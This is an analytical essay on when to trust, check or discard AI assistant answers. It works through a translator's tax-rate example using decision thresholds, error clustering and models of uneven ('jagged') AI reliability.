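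If the thermometer fails just as often but always shows a number between 0 and 10 when it fails, the owner's knowledge of the climate no longer helps, and her confidence in a reading returns to 90 percent. Most of a language model's errors are plausible in this way. A tax adviser may notice that 25 percent is wrong for this treaty, but the translator has no reason to find it odd.

Hardwig says a layperson who asks the right questions might expose a few quacks, but only the more obvious ones. AI answers give users even less to judge by, and some of the signs people look for are misleading. *Lighthouse* cites research in which even random citations increased users' trust. Confident wording isn't much more reliable, because a model can express high confidence in a recommendation and then reverse it when asked again, as Vardi and Sedoc point out.

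The third premise is therefore ambiguous. It could mean that the translator hasn't noticed anything wrong, which will be true of almost every answer she gets, including most of the wrong ones. Or it could mean that there is nothing wrong for anyone to notice, which she can't know. The argument still works on the first, weaker reading, but she can't treat an answer as more reliable than average just because it looks fine to her.

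### Whether an AI answer counts as testimony

When a tax adviser tells the translator a rate, the adviser also vouches for it. The translator can ask how the adviser knows, and complain if the rate turns out to be wrong. Philosophers call this kind of statement "testimony", even outside court. Hardwig says that when people rely on others who rely on others, the chain must end with somebody who has the evidence.

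It is hard to find a person who vouches for an AI answer. *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science* (2026) argues that a language model breaks the link between a claim and its sources, because it draws on more sources than it can name and no speaker stakes a reputation on the claim. The online essay *LLM-generated text is not testimony* raises the same objection about reputation. Citations restore part of the link, but an invented reference looks just like a real one.

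Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, draw a stronger conclusion. They follow the philosopher Robert Brandom, for whom asserting something means taking responsibility for defending it. They argue that machines can't take responsibility, so an AI system's output is not testimony and gives nobody a reason to believe anything unless a person vouches for it. Butlin and Viebahn, in *AI assertion*, similarly hold that only something subject to sanctions can make assertions.

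Freiman (2024), in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, argues that the usual definitions of testimony exclude machines by assuming a human speaker. They require a speaker who intends to inform, and whom others can hold to account and trust in the full sense that allows for betrayal. Yet people learn things from talking machines. Freiman proposes a separate category, AI-testimony, for statements that a machine produces without direct human involvement and that seem to the listener like a person's.

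Other papers disagree about whether AI answers need a separate category. *Chatting with Bots* calls chatbots "proto-assertors", meaning that their output falls short of full assertion. *How is "AI testimony" possible?* defends the idea of AI testimony and argues that no intermediate category, such as "quasi-testimony", is needed.

This may matter little to the translator. Sparrow and Flenady discuss Brandom's example of a parrot that reliably squawks "that is red" when it sees something red. The parrot isn't asserting anything, but Brandom accepts that a listener can infer that something red is nearby, just as she could from a light sensor. Sparrow and Flenady also allow that a person might be justified in vouching for a machine after observing over time that it is reliable. The argument from a known success rate needs little more than this, so it can hold even if AI answers are not testimony.

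The parrot is reliable about only one thing, but an assistant will answer questions about almost anything. Its answers therefore have no single correlation with the truth, which again raises the problem of choosing a reference class.

Freiman also discusses an example from Elizabeth Fricker, who calls automated railway announcements "fake testimony" but thinks that a passenger who discovers that a machine is speaking still has good reason to believe the announcement. This seems right, but railway staff normally correct the timetable behind the announcement when it changes. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) argues that the human origin of a model's training text supports its answers only if corrections survive the training. A recent change to a tax rate may well not survive if most of the training text predates it.

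Because no one is accountable for the assistant's answer, the translator also loses a useful test. She can ask a human adviser to put the rate in writing, and hesitation could be a sign of doubt, because the adviser would have to answer for a mistake. An assistant will put any rate in writing, so its willingness to do so isn't evidence that the rate is right.

### Believing a claim and acting on it

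Suppose a guidebook contains 300 statements about opening hours, prices and bus routes, and its author admits in the preface that some of them must be wrong, though she doesn't know which. If each statement has a 99 percent chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance that all 300 are right is 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5 percent. A reader can reasonably believe each statement while also believing that the book contains mistakes. Like this preface, a notice that an AI assistant can make mistakes is true but doesn't help the user decide which claims to doubt.

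The translator's invoice depends on the treaty, the rate, the form and the deadline all being right. If each has a 90 percent chance of being right and the errors are independent, the chance that all four are right is about 66 percent. That chance rises to 90 percent if the errors always occur together, for instance because the assistant picked the wrong treaty and everything else followed from it, and falls to 60 percent if no two ever do. She may be justified in being fairly sure of each claim and still be too confident in the plan as a whole.

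She can also use the rate without believing it. If she believed it outright, she would stop looking for a better source, and might pass the figure on to a colleague or set next year's prices by it. She can instead use it provisionally for this invoice, remembering where it came from and being ready to correct it.

Hardwig says that when experts disagree, a layperson must either suspend belief or, if that is impossible or undesirable, settle the matter on a basis that isn't rational. The translator can suspend belief about the rate and still send her invoice on time. How sure she should be of the rate depends on the evidence, not on the size of the fee, but what she should do also depends on what a mistake would cost. Being 90 percent sure may be enough for an invoice she can reissue next month, but not for a five-year contract with the rate built into the price.

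## When using an unchecked answer pays

Whether the translator should use the assistant's tax rate depends on how much time it saves her, how likely it is to be wrong, and what a mistake would cost. A small model shows how these fit together. Its numbers are made up, and it counts everything in minutes, so she has to convert any money at her hourly rate. It has six quantities:

- *s* is the time the answer saves her, compared with finding out some other way.
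- *e* is the chance that the answer is wrong.
- *L* is the loss if she uses a wrong answer without noticing.
- *c* is the cost of checking.
- *d* is the share of wrong answers that a check catches.
- *r* is the cost of redoing the work after she catches an error.

She gains *s* − *eL* on average if she uses the answer unchecked, and nothing if she doesn't use it. If she checks, she loses *c* every time. When the answer is wrong, she also loses *r* if she catches the error or *L* if she misses it, so her average gain is *s* − *c* − *e*[*dr* + (1 − *d*)*L*].

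Checking is better than using the answer unchecked when *c* is less than *ed*(*L* − *r*), the chance of catching an error times how much catching it saves her. If she cannot check, using the answer is worthwhile only when *e* is below *s*/*L*.

Suppose an AI answer saves a user 30 minutes of asking around, and 8 percent of such answers are wrong. A 10-minute check catches 90 percent of the errors, but when she catches one, she still has to spend the 30 minutes asking around. She would lose two hours to a wrong rate on one invoice, 20 hours if it was on a year's invoices, and 100 hours if it was in the price of a five-year contract.

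| Loss from an undetected error | Gain if unchecked | Gain if checked | Best choice | Tolerable error rate if no check is possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 minutes | 20.4 | 16.9 | Use it unchecked | 25% |
| 1,200 minutes | −66 | 8.2 | Check it | 2.5% |
| 6,000 minutes | −450 | −30.2 | Don't use it | 0.5% |

She is 92 percent sure of the rate in all three cases, but she should do something different in each. With the other numbers fixed, she should use the answer unchecked if a mistake would lose her less than 169 minutes, check it if the loss would be between that and about 37 hours, and find the rate some other way if the loss would be greater.

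The model assumes that the other way is always right. If the other way is sometimes wrong, only the assistant's extra errors count against using the assistant. Suppose the client's bookkeeper would get the rate wrong 6 percent of the time, and a wrong rate loses the translator 1,200 minutes. Using the assistant unchecked would leave her 6 minutes better off than asking the bookkeeper, instead of 66 minutes worse off, though checking would still be better. If her only alternative is a guess that is wrong half the time, the assistant helps her even if it saves no time.

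### What a check is worth

Decision theorists call the benefit of a check the value of information. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) defines it as how much a signal could reduce someone's expected loss if they used it as well as possible. This value is never negative, because they can always ignore the signal. In practice, though, people may misread the signal or give it too much weight.

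The value of the translator's check is the difference between the most time she could gain if checking took no time and the most she can gain without checking. When a mistake loses her 120 minutes, an instant check would raise her gain from 20.4 to 26.9 minutes. The check is therefore worth 6.5 minutes, less than the 10 it takes. When a mistake loses her 1,200 minutes, she would not use the answer without a check, so her gain without one is zero. The check is then worth 18.2 minutes, more than the 10 it takes.

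If a mistake would lose her 6,000 minutes, checking the answer doesn't help, because she should turn it down whether or not it passes. Passing the check lowers the chance that the rate is wrong from 8 percent to about 0.9 percent, but the expected loss is still 52 minutes, which is more than the 30 she would save by using the answer.

In *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this for AI agents that act on stored facts. In their example, an agent with a shipping address saved 60 days ago should send routine documents there without checking, but confirm the address before sending something valuable. If the check is imperfect and the possible loss is large enough, the agent should skip the check and decline to act. In one test, basing checks on the action the agent was about to take cut the cost of checking by 34 percent compared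 with a fixed policy that had the same information.

A check that caught every error would be worth up to 27.6 minutes of the translator's time, even if a mistake meant losing 6,000 minutes or more. For the five-year contract, a perfect check would be worth using if it took 25 minutes, but one that missed a tenth of the errors would not be worth using even if it took no time.

### Accept, verify or discard in published models

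Doctors have reasoned this way for decades. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer, 1980) derives two cut-offs for the probability that a patient has a disease. The doctor should withhold treatment below the lower cut-off, treat without testing above the higher one, and test only in between. *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* applies this to children with fever in places where malaria is common. If no test is available, a fever alone justifies treatment, because malaria can kill these children and treatment is fairly cheap.

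The translator has two cut-offs as well, this time for the assistant's error rate:

| Loss from an undetected error | Use unchecked if the error rate is | Check if it is | Don't use if it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 minutes | below 12% | 12% to 51% | above 51% |
| 1,200 minutes | below 0.95% | 0.95% to 13.6% | above 13.6% |
| 6,000 minutes | below 0.19% | 0.19% to 3.2% | above 3.2% |

*AI-Augmented Research* (Kuhle, 2026) has a similar model, in which a researcher can ignore, verify or trust a paper. A correct paper is worth *V* to the researcher, a wrong one does damage *D*, and the author's reputation *ρ* is the probability that the paper is correct. Trusting the paper yields *ρV* − (1 − *ρ*)*D*, and verifying it yields *ρV* − *c*, where *c* is the effort of verifying. The researcher should verify when *ρ* is between *c*/*V* and 1 − *c*/*D*. This is the translator's model when the check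 is perfect and redoing the work takes as much time as the answer saved.

The range in which checking makes sense shrinks from both ends as checks take longer, and eventually disappears. For the translator, with a loss of 1,200 minutes, it disappears when a check takes more than 26 minutes. Kuhle also points out that making a check means giving up whatever else the reader could have checked in that time. If AI produces more papers for the same number of readers, each check means giving up more, so readers ignore more of the unknown authors and trust more of the established ones without checking. Someone who asks an assistant 50 questions a day has the same problem.

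Some checks take so little effort that the user can run them on every answer, such as asking the model again to see whether it agrees with itself. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) shows that if such a check produces a well-calibrated score, the best policy is to accept answers with high scores, reject those with low scores and send the rest for a more demanding check. The score also has to be higher for answers that are more likely to be right, because a score of 92 percent for every answer wouldn't help the translator decide which ones to check.

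None of these models shows what people really do. In *PA-User*, Zerhoudi (2026) simulated 200 users who could accept, verify or discard answers written by people or by ChatGPT, with checks that were right 80 percent of the time. Users who accepted everything had a regret rate of 17.1 percent on medical and financial questions. When their effort was limited, users checked 34.5 percent of all answers and the regret rate fell to 12.2 percent. With no limit, they checked 70.2 percent and it fell to 5.1 percent. Zerhoudi writes that users with limited effort achieved 94 percent of the possible reduction, but these figures work out to 41 percent, with about half as much checking.

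### Many claims in one document

If a document contains 20 claims, each with an independent 2 percent chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or 33 percent.

Whether errors cluster matters only if the losses don't simply add up. If the translator loses an hour for each wrong claim, her expected loss is 20 × 0.02 × 60 = 24 minutes, whether or not the errors cluster. But if the client returns the whole document for any error, and she loses two hours however many errors there are, her expected loss is about 40 minutes when errors are independent. That is more than the 30 minutes she saved, even though each claim looked safe by itself. Clustering would reduce this loss because fewer documents would contain errors.

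Luo, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation*, measured how errors were spread across real documents. Four AI systems wrote 1,440 memos about 30 companies from official filings. A program split the memos into 77,272 claims and compared each with the filings. The last column below is calculated from the claims per memo and the error rate.

| System | Claims per memo | Claims that the filings contradict | Memos with at least one | Expected if errors were independent |
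|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex (GPT-5.5) | 63.2 | 1.77% | 36.9% | 68% |
| Claude Code (Sonnet 4.6) | 49.8 | 1.28% | 40.6% | 47% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 48.4 | 1.17% | 40.3% | 43% |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash | 53.3 | 1.19% | 41.1% | 47% |

The independence formula works fairly well for three of the systems but badly for Codex, which made the most errors per claim yet had the fewest faulty memos. Its faulty memos averaged three errors each, about twice as many as those of the other systems. A third of its errors were false statements that a company had not disclosed some figure, and it sometimes repeated the same one several times. In a memo on Home Depot, it wrote in three sections that the company had not disclosed its comparable sales growth, which the earnings release gives as 0.8 percent.

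People reviewed 200 of the contradictions the program found and confirmed 94 percent. The program may have missed others. Luo and colleagues also audited claims the program had marked as correct, but their paper still has placeholders for those results.

Longer answers are riskier even if each claim in them is as reliable as those in shorter answers. *AgenticFinBench* (2026), a test of AI on financial questions, sorted the answers of the model Kimi K3 by how many claims they contained. The share of answers with at least one unconfirmed claim rose from 43 percent in the quarter of answers with the fewest claims to 81 percent in the quarter with the most, while the share of claims that were unconfirmed stayed between 3.6 and 4.6 percent.

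The translator can apply the rule about *c* and *ed*(*L* − *r*) to each claim separately instead of checking them all. At Illingworth's two minutes per claim, checking 20 claims would take 40 minutes, which is longer than the answer saved her. If only errors in the rate and the deadline could cause her a loss, she can check those two in four minutes and leave the rest.

Sometimes each step of an answer depends on the one before, so an early error spoils everything after it. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, gave GPT-6 Astra chains of 16 arithmetic steps of this kind. It got 4.9 percent of the steps wrong. At that error rate, the formula predicts that 45 percent of the chains will come out right, and 51 out of 100 did.

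Zhao and colleagues also worked out how often to check such a chain if a failed check means going back to the last point that passed. The best interval is roughly the square root of the ratio between the work a check takes (measured in steps) and the error rate per step. When a check took as much work as 1, 4 or 16 steps, the intervals that required the least work, among those they tried, were 4, 8 and 16 steps. A check that takes four times as much work should therefore happen about half as often.

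### Losses that fall on other people

Suppose a wrong rate on an invoice makes the translator lose two hours and her client another 20. She should use the answer unchecked if she counts only her own loss. But when her client's loss is included, using it unchecked loses 76 minutes on average, while checking it gains 7.

*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) analyses this conflict between a worker and an employer. The worker can do a task by hand, give it to an AI system, or use the system and check the result. If the employer loses more from mistakes than the worker does, even a worker with accurate beliefs and no bias may check less than the employer would want. A small difference in a worker's ability to spot errors can also determine whether checking is worth the effort, so the amount of checking can change abruptly.

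A more accurate assistant can lead to more unnoticed errors. With a loss of 1,200 minutes, the translator should check if at least 0.95 percent of the answers are wrong. If an update brings the error rate just below that and she stops checking, the share of answers that are wrong without her noticing rises from about one in 1,050 to one in 105. For her, the time saved on checks makes up for the extra errors, but the client bears part of the loss and gets none of that time.

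### Losses that cannot be undone

An average is a good guide when someone makes many similar decisions and can recover from each mistake. If the translator uses hundreds of answers a year and a mistake wastes an afternoon at most, the time she saves will probably make up for the time she loses.

This reasoning fails if one mistake could put her out of business. Suppose each answer saves her 30 minutes but has a one in 10,000 chance of ruining her. Using 1,000 answers would save her 500 hours but carry a 9.5 percent chance of ruin. Counting ruin as lost minutes and averaging it in leaves out that she could not keep working to earn the loss back.

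Rare large losses also make *L* hard to estimate from experience. Suppose she loses two hours to 99 percent of undetected errors and 1,000 hours to the other 1 percent. Her average loss is about 12 hours, so she should check. But after 20 errors, there is an 82 percent chance that she has lost only two hours to each, so she would probably conclude that checking is a waste of time.

Wang and colleagues guard against severe losses by letting their agent act only if the expected loss is low enough and the probability of serious harm is also below a fixed cap. The translator could likewise decide never to rely on the assistant alone for anything that might bankrupt her, however much time it would save.

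### Rough bounds instead of exact numbers

Hardly anyone who uses an assistant knows *e* or *L*, and *e* varies from question to question, but the rule may still help without exact figures. Doctors rarely have exact figures either. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* (2023) describes how they usually weigh harms and benefits by intuition. They may treat malaria when it is not very probable, because it can kill quickly, but want to be nearly certain of cancer before starting chemotherapy.

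Rough limits are often enough to decide. If the translator is confident that the assistant is wrong at most 20 percent of the time and that she would lose at most two hours to a mistake, her expected loss is at most 24 minutes, so an answer that saves 30 minutes is worth using unchecked even at those limits. If the assistant is wrong at least 1 percent of the time and she would lose at least 100 hours to a mistake, her expected loss is at least 60 minutes, so she shouldn't use the same answer unchecked.

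Between these extremes, checking is often right for a wide range of error rates. If a wrong answer would lose her 20 hours (1,200 minutes), checking is the best choice whether the assistant is wrong 1 percent of the time or 13 percent. An unnecessary check wastes only about 10 minutes, while skipping a necessary one could lose her the 20 hours, so if she isn't sure whether the error rate is above the lower cut-off, she should check.

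She will find it much harder to establish that an error rate is low enough for her to skip the check. If she can't check new answers and a mistake would lose her 1,200 minutes, the error rate has to be below 2.5 percent. To be 95 percent confident of that from her own experience, she would need about 119 similar answers in a row to be right. For the 0.5 percent that the five-year contract requires, she would need about 600. Few people ask that many questions of one kind, and fewer find out whether all the answers were right.

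The results are also sensitive to *d*, which is easy to overestimate. With a loss of 1,200 minutes and an error rate of 8 percent, a check is worth doing if it catches 90 percent of errors but not if it catches 80 percent, the figure in Zerhoudi's simulation. Checking against a website that has the same outdated rate as the assistant would catch none of the errors caused by a recent change in the law. The translator should look for the date of a page's last update before she spends 10 minutes on it.

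## Reliability that varies from question to question

The 8 percent error rate in the translator's calculations is an average, and it may not fit any particular question. Suppose the assistant is wrong 0.5 percent of the time on four-fifths of her questions and 38 percent of the time on the rest. The average is still 8 percent. If each mistake loses her 1,200 minutes, then on average she loses 66 minutes per question by using every answer unchecked and gains 8.2 by checking them all, as before. But if she could tell which questions were in the reliable group, she could use those answers unchecked, ignore the others and gain an average of 19.2 minutes per question.

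Error rates vary this much in practice. *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (2025) examined 800 question-answer pairs from real conversations with 25 language models. Hallucinations appeared in 31.4 percent of the pairs overall, but the rate was 60 percent for maths problems and for questions about dates and times. A user who went by the average would have trusted the answers about dates far too much. These models are now outdated, so today's rates are probably lower.

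The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy called this unevenness "jagged intelligence". In a field experiment, AI improved management consultants' work on some tasks and worsened it on others that looked similar, a divide the study called a "jagged technological frontier". In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), the economist Joshua Gans works out what this unevenness means for someone deciding whether to use an assistant.

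### Known points and the gaps between them

In Gans's model, every answer is a number and the questions form a line, with similar questions next to each other. For example, the questions could be what translators charged per word, on average, in each year. The assistant has the correct figure for a few scattered years, which Gans calls knowledge points. It estimates the figure for any other year by drawing a straight line between the nearest known years on either side.

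The true rate doesn't follow a straight line. Gans assumes that it wanders at random, in what mathematicians call a Brownian motion, so the further a year is from the known ones, the less they reveal about it. If the nearest known points are at distances *a* and *b*, the expected squared error of the estimate, or error variance, is

σ² = *ab*/(*a* + *b*)

Suppose the assistant has the rates for 1990 and 2000, and the rate typically moves by about one cent a year. The error variance is 1 × 9/10 = 0.9 for 1991 and 5 × 5/10 = 2.5 for 1995, so the typical errors are about 0.95 cents and 1.6 cents. If the known years were 1994 and 1996, the typical error for 1995 would be about 0.7 cents. The user sees a single figure in each case and cannot tell how far away the known years are.

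The error variance averages *X*/6 over the positions in a gap of length *X*. Answers are therefore less reliable on average in long gaps than in short ones, and long gaps also contain more of the questions.

Gans illustrates this with a bridge whose pylons are the knowledge points and whose planks sag more on longer spans. The spans alternate between 2 metres and 8 metres, so an engineer who averages them gets 5 metres. But someone walking across spends 20 percent of the time on short spans and 80 percent on long ones, so the average span the walker experiences is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. A walker who needs that average to be below 6 should stay off the bridge, although it looks safe from the engineer's average. Statisticians call this the inspection paradox.

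The difference is larger when the points fall at random. If there are λ points per unit of length on average, the mean gap is 1/λ, but the gap that a random question falls in has a mean length of 2/λ. This is because the nearest known point is 1/λ away on average in each direction, and the gap is the sum of the two distances. The expected error variance is therefore

(1/6) × (2/λ) = 1/(3λ)

For example, if one year in every five is known, the mean gap between known years is five years, but a question about a random year falls in a gap of ten years on average. Using the mean gap to predict the error variance would give half the true figure.

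The argument does not require random spacing. For any spacing, the average gap around a random question is 1 + CV² times the mean gap, where CV is the standard deviation of the gaps divided by their mean. On the bridge, the mean gap is 5 metres and CV is 3/5, so the walker's average is 5 × 1.36 = 6.8 metres. The two averages are equal only when the spacing is perfectly even. Gans also shows that the paradox holds when questions differ in several ways at once instead of lying on a line, although the error no longer has such a simple formula.

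The model fits some facts better than others. An assistant can estimate a price in 1995 from the prices in nearby years, but it can't work out a tax treaty's rate by averaging the rates in similar treaties. If one treaty sets a rate of 10 percent and another sets 15, a third is unlikely to set 12.5. Gans also measures how far off an answer is, whereas a withholding rate is either right or wrong. His formulas are therefore a poor guide to how often the translator's assistant will be wrong. The inspection paradox still applies to her, though, if a large share of her questions are about subjects the assistant covers badly.

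### The value of knowing where the gaps are

Gans sets the value of using an answer at 1 − σ²/*q*, where σ² is the answer's error variance and *q* is the largest error variance at which it is still worth using. A perfect answer is worth 1, and not using the assistant is worth 0. The previous section's rule has the same form. The translator's gain from using an unchecked answer was *s* − *eL*, or *s*(1 − *e*/(*s*/*L*)), so the error rate *e* corresponds to σ² and the tolerable error rate *s*/*L* corresponds to *q*.

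A user who can't see where the gaps are has to decide on the basis of the average. Since the expected error variance is 1/(3λ), the expected value of each answer is

1 − 1/(3λ*q*) = 1 − 1/*R*, where *R* = 3λ*q*

*R* is the error the user can tolerate divided by the expected error. She should use the assistant only if *R* is at least 1. At *R* = 0.8, using every answer is worth, on average, −0.25 times the value of a perfect answer. If a perfect answer would save the translator 30 minutes, she loses an average of 7.5 minutes per question.

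A benchmark that gives every gap the same weight would put the error variance at 1/(6λ), and she would wrongly expect a gain of 0.375 instead of a loss of 0.25. Gans thinks that organisations often buy AI systems based on scores like this, and that their employees then find the systems less reliable than expected.

Someone who could see the error variance for each question would use an answer only when it was below *q*. At *R* = 0.8, this user would accept about 52 percent of the answers and gain about 0.28 per question on average, counting the declined answers as zero. For the translator, this would be a gain of about 8 minutes per question. The table gives the results of Gans's formulas as the density of known points doubles, with *q* fixed:

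| *R* | Value of using every answer | Value of using only worthwhile answers | Share of answers used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | −1.50 | 0.14 | 29% |
| 0.8 | −0.25 | 0.28 | 52% |
| 1.6 | 0.38 | 0.48 | 80% |
| 3.2 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 97% |

Seeing local reliability is most valuable when the assistant is almost good enough to use for everything. The information is worth 0.14 at *R* = 0.4, where the user would otherwise not use the assistant. It is worth about 0.34 at *R* = 1, but only about 0.01 at *R* = 3.2, where nearly every answer is worth using anyway.

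The informed user gains at every value of *R*, however small, because some questions always lie so close to a known point that the error is negligible. Real assistants may not give any answers that safe. In the example at the start of this section, the assistant is wrong 0.5 percent of the time even on its reliable questions. If the translator can't check anything and would lose more than 100 hours to a mistake, knowing which group a question belongs to doesn't help her, because neither group is safe enough.

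Knowing where the gaps are would also help a user decide when to pay for more computation. Many assistants have a slower reasoning mode, which Gans treats as extra noisy evidence about the answer. If this mode is good enough for its price, an informed user would choose the fast mode for questions near a known point and the reasoning mode for harder ones. She would decline the hardest questions only if the reasoning mode's errors were still too large for her. A user without this information has to choose one mode for every question.

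### Why better models can stay uneven

Gans represents a larger model, more training data or better retrieval as an increase in λ, which makes errors smaller everywhere but leaves some questions much riskier than others. Doubling the number of pylons shortens the spans to 1 and 4 metres and lowers the walker's average from 6.8 to 3.4 metres. But the walker still spends 80 percent of the time on the longer spans, and the walker's average is still 1.36 times the engineer's. With randomly placed points, the ratio stays at 2 however many points there are.

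How much the new points help the walker depends heavily on where they go. Suppose a developer can add one pylon to a 10-metre stretch made up of an 8-metre span and a 2-metre span. Putting it in the middle of the 8-metre span would lower the walker's average from 6.8 to 3.6 metres, while putting it in the middle of the 2-metre span would lower it only to 6.6. The engineer's average would fall from 5 to 3.3 metres either way, so a developer judged by that number has no reason to prefer the long span.

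Training data may favour the short spans. The survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) says that larger models tend to improve most on facts that appear often in the training text, while models retain rare facts less reliably. *Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation* (2026) offers a different theory, in which training effort is limited and directing more of it to one ability can leave less for another. On either account, an AI model could become more uneven while improving on average. Gans's model with random points rules this out.

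Performance can also become more even from one version of a model to the next. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) proposes an index of how much a model's performance, relative to people's, varies between tasks. In its worked example, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 2 standard deviations above the human average on a maths contest but 1 below it on visual puzzles. Gemini 3 Pro scored 2.3 above on the maths contest and 0.5 above on the puzzles, so the index fell from 1.50 to 0.91.

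The example has only two tasks, and Morris and colleagues meant it to illustrate the method. The fall may also be partly an artefact of the maths contest, which has 15 questions. Gemini 3 Pro got 14.25 of them right on average, so its score had almost no room to rise. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports that the best scores on all the major benchmarks it followed rose between 2020 and 2025 but passed 90 percent at different times. A model's performance can look more even simply because the tests in its strongest subjects have no harder questions left.

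*The Chronicles of RiDiC* (2026) found that GPT-5 answered factual questions more accurately than the smaller models in every domain tested, on both well-known and obscure subjects. Its accuracy still varied by domain, and the domains that were hard for one model were generally hard for the others. This helps the translator somewhat, because what she learns about one assistant's weak subjects may also apply to the next one she uses.

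### Learning where an assistant works

No one can see the gaps directly, so users have to find them by testing answers. This takes a long time if they ask about many different things. The translator needed 119 right answers in a row to establish an error rate below 2.5 percent for one kind of question. For ten kinds with unrelated error rates, she would need 119 for each, or 1,190 in total.

She can do better if similar questions have similar error rates, because she can then learn about similar questions from each test. This helps less when questions can differ in more ways. Suppose each test covers a tenth of the range of each feature. If questions differ only in, say, how recently the rule changed, ten tests are enough. If they also differ by country, type of income and size of payment, she needs 10 × 10 × 10 × 10 = 10,000.

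Gans derives a bound for a user who always tests the assistant on the question where she is least sure of its reliability. After enough tests, her greatest remaining uncertainty is at most proportional to γₜ/*t*, where *t* is the number of tests and γₜ is the most that any *t* tests could reveal. For a narrow set of similar tasks, γₜ grows slowly and the uncertainty soon becomes small. For questions that differ in many ways, γₜ can grow almost as fast as *t*, and the bound barely falls. Gans proves that learning is at least this fast, so a user might learn faster, even though he calls the bound a "speed limit".

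Real users may well be slower, because they misjudge which questions are similarly hard for an AI model. For example, an assistant that handles a difficult tax treaty may miscount the days until a filing deadline. In an experiment in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024), people saw answers to chemistry and logic questions without knowing whether a person or an AI model had written them, and guessed how the same source would do on other questions. Their guesses matched people's performance better than the AI models' performance.

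Users also stop testing an assistant on tasks where they have given up on it. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues gave 577 people an AI tool for drawing diagrams, with an error rate of 10, 30 or 50 percent. People who saw more errors used it less. This is sensible while the tool stays the same, but people who have stopped using it won't notice when it improves.

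Gans calls this the abstention trap. Suppose the translator stopped asking about colloquial expressions in 2025 because only 30 percent of the answers were right. If a new model gets 95 percent right, she doesn't benefit because she no longer asks. Gans proves that improvements on questions too far from any a user has tested don't benefit her until she tries one. The translator may gradually discover the improvement if the new model also does better on questions at the edge of what she already uses it for, since success there is evidence about the questions just beyond.

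The trap probably does more harm now that models are improving faster. The best net score on Artificial Analysis' factual test rose from just above zero to 67 within a year, so a user who still relies on what she learned in 2025 is avoiding many questions that assistants now answer well. For simplicity, Gans assumes that updates never make any answer worse. If some do, the translator also needs to retest the kinds of question she already trusts the assistant to answer.

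### Where people's questions fall

Gans's result depends heavily on the assumption that questions fall evenly along the line. If people mostly ask about subjects the training data cover well, the inspection paradox can disappear or reverse. A walker who spends 80 percent of the time on the 2-metre spans averages 3.2 metres underfoot, which is better than the engineer's average of 5. The two averages are equal when the walker spends half the time on each kind of span.

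Gans (2026) makes this condition explicit in the abstract of *Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, a retitled version of the paper. Losses in use exceed those on the benchmark exactly when an organisation most often uses the system for the tasks it handles worst. Determining whether this is true requires evidence about what people ask.

People ask chatbots about many obscure subjects. *WildHallucinations* (2024) collected 7,917 people, places, products and other subjects from real users' conversations with chatbots, and 52 percent had no Wikipedia page. But the collection counts each subject once, and a famous one may come up in thousands of conversations, so well over half of all questions could still be about subjects with a page. *Beyond Questions* (2026) found that 62 percent of the entries in its sample from Wikidata, a public database, had fewer than 20 recorded facts, but that figure also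 doesn't reflect how often people ask about each entry.

Error rates in ordinary use suggest that benchmark questions are often harder than the ones people ask. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, it reported that 4.8 percent of the model's responses to real ChatGPT traffic contained a major factual error, with web browsing and thinking mode on. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* reports that a smaller version of the model gave wrong answers 26 percent of the time on SimpleQA, a test of difficult factual questions. The comparison is rough, because the models differ and browsing helps, but the result is the opposite of what Gans's model predicts for a benchmark that gives every gap equal weight. Benchmark makers pick hard questions, so their tests can overrepresent long gaps.

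Neither pattern holds for every user. People tend to ask about things they don't know, which pushes their questions towards obscure subjects, but they also ask about whatever is in the news. The translator's questions about treaty rules for foreign freelancers probably fall in longer gaps than most people's. An error rate from general ChatGPT traffic would then be too low for her, even if it is accurate for the average user.

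### Confidence and abstention as warnings

No assistant can show its user the true error rate for each question, but some signals are related to it. Gans suggests treating such a signal as the true error variance plus random noise. The user does almost as well as if she could see the gaps when there is very little noise, but she has to go back to deciding by the average when there is a great deal of it.

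A warning can be right most of the time and still be too inaccurate to be useful. In the translator example, the assistant is wrong on 0.5 percent of some questions and 38 percent of others. If it flags 70 percent of its answers to the unreliable questions and, by mistake, 10 percent of its answers to the reliable ones, and she uses every unflagged answer, 3.4 percent of the answers she uses will be wrong. Each mistake loses her 1,200 minutes, so on average she would lose about 8 minutes per question and would do better to ignore the assistant. She would roughly break even if it flagged 80 percent of the unreliable questions, and gain nearly 9 minutes per question if it flagged 90 percent.

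The probability that a model assigns to the words of its own answer could be used to flag answers that may be wrong. In *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?*, Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi (2026) tested this on six small open models. In a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, the right one had the higher probability 73 to 86 percent of the time, depending on the model, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance.

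Asaria and colleagues then trained the models to say "I'm not sure" when this probability was low. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model's error rate on the questions it answered fell from 44.5 percent to 16.4 percent, but it answered only 38 percent of them. As a share of all questions, wrong answers therefore fell from about 45 percent to 6 percent, and right answers fell from about 56 percent to 32 percent.

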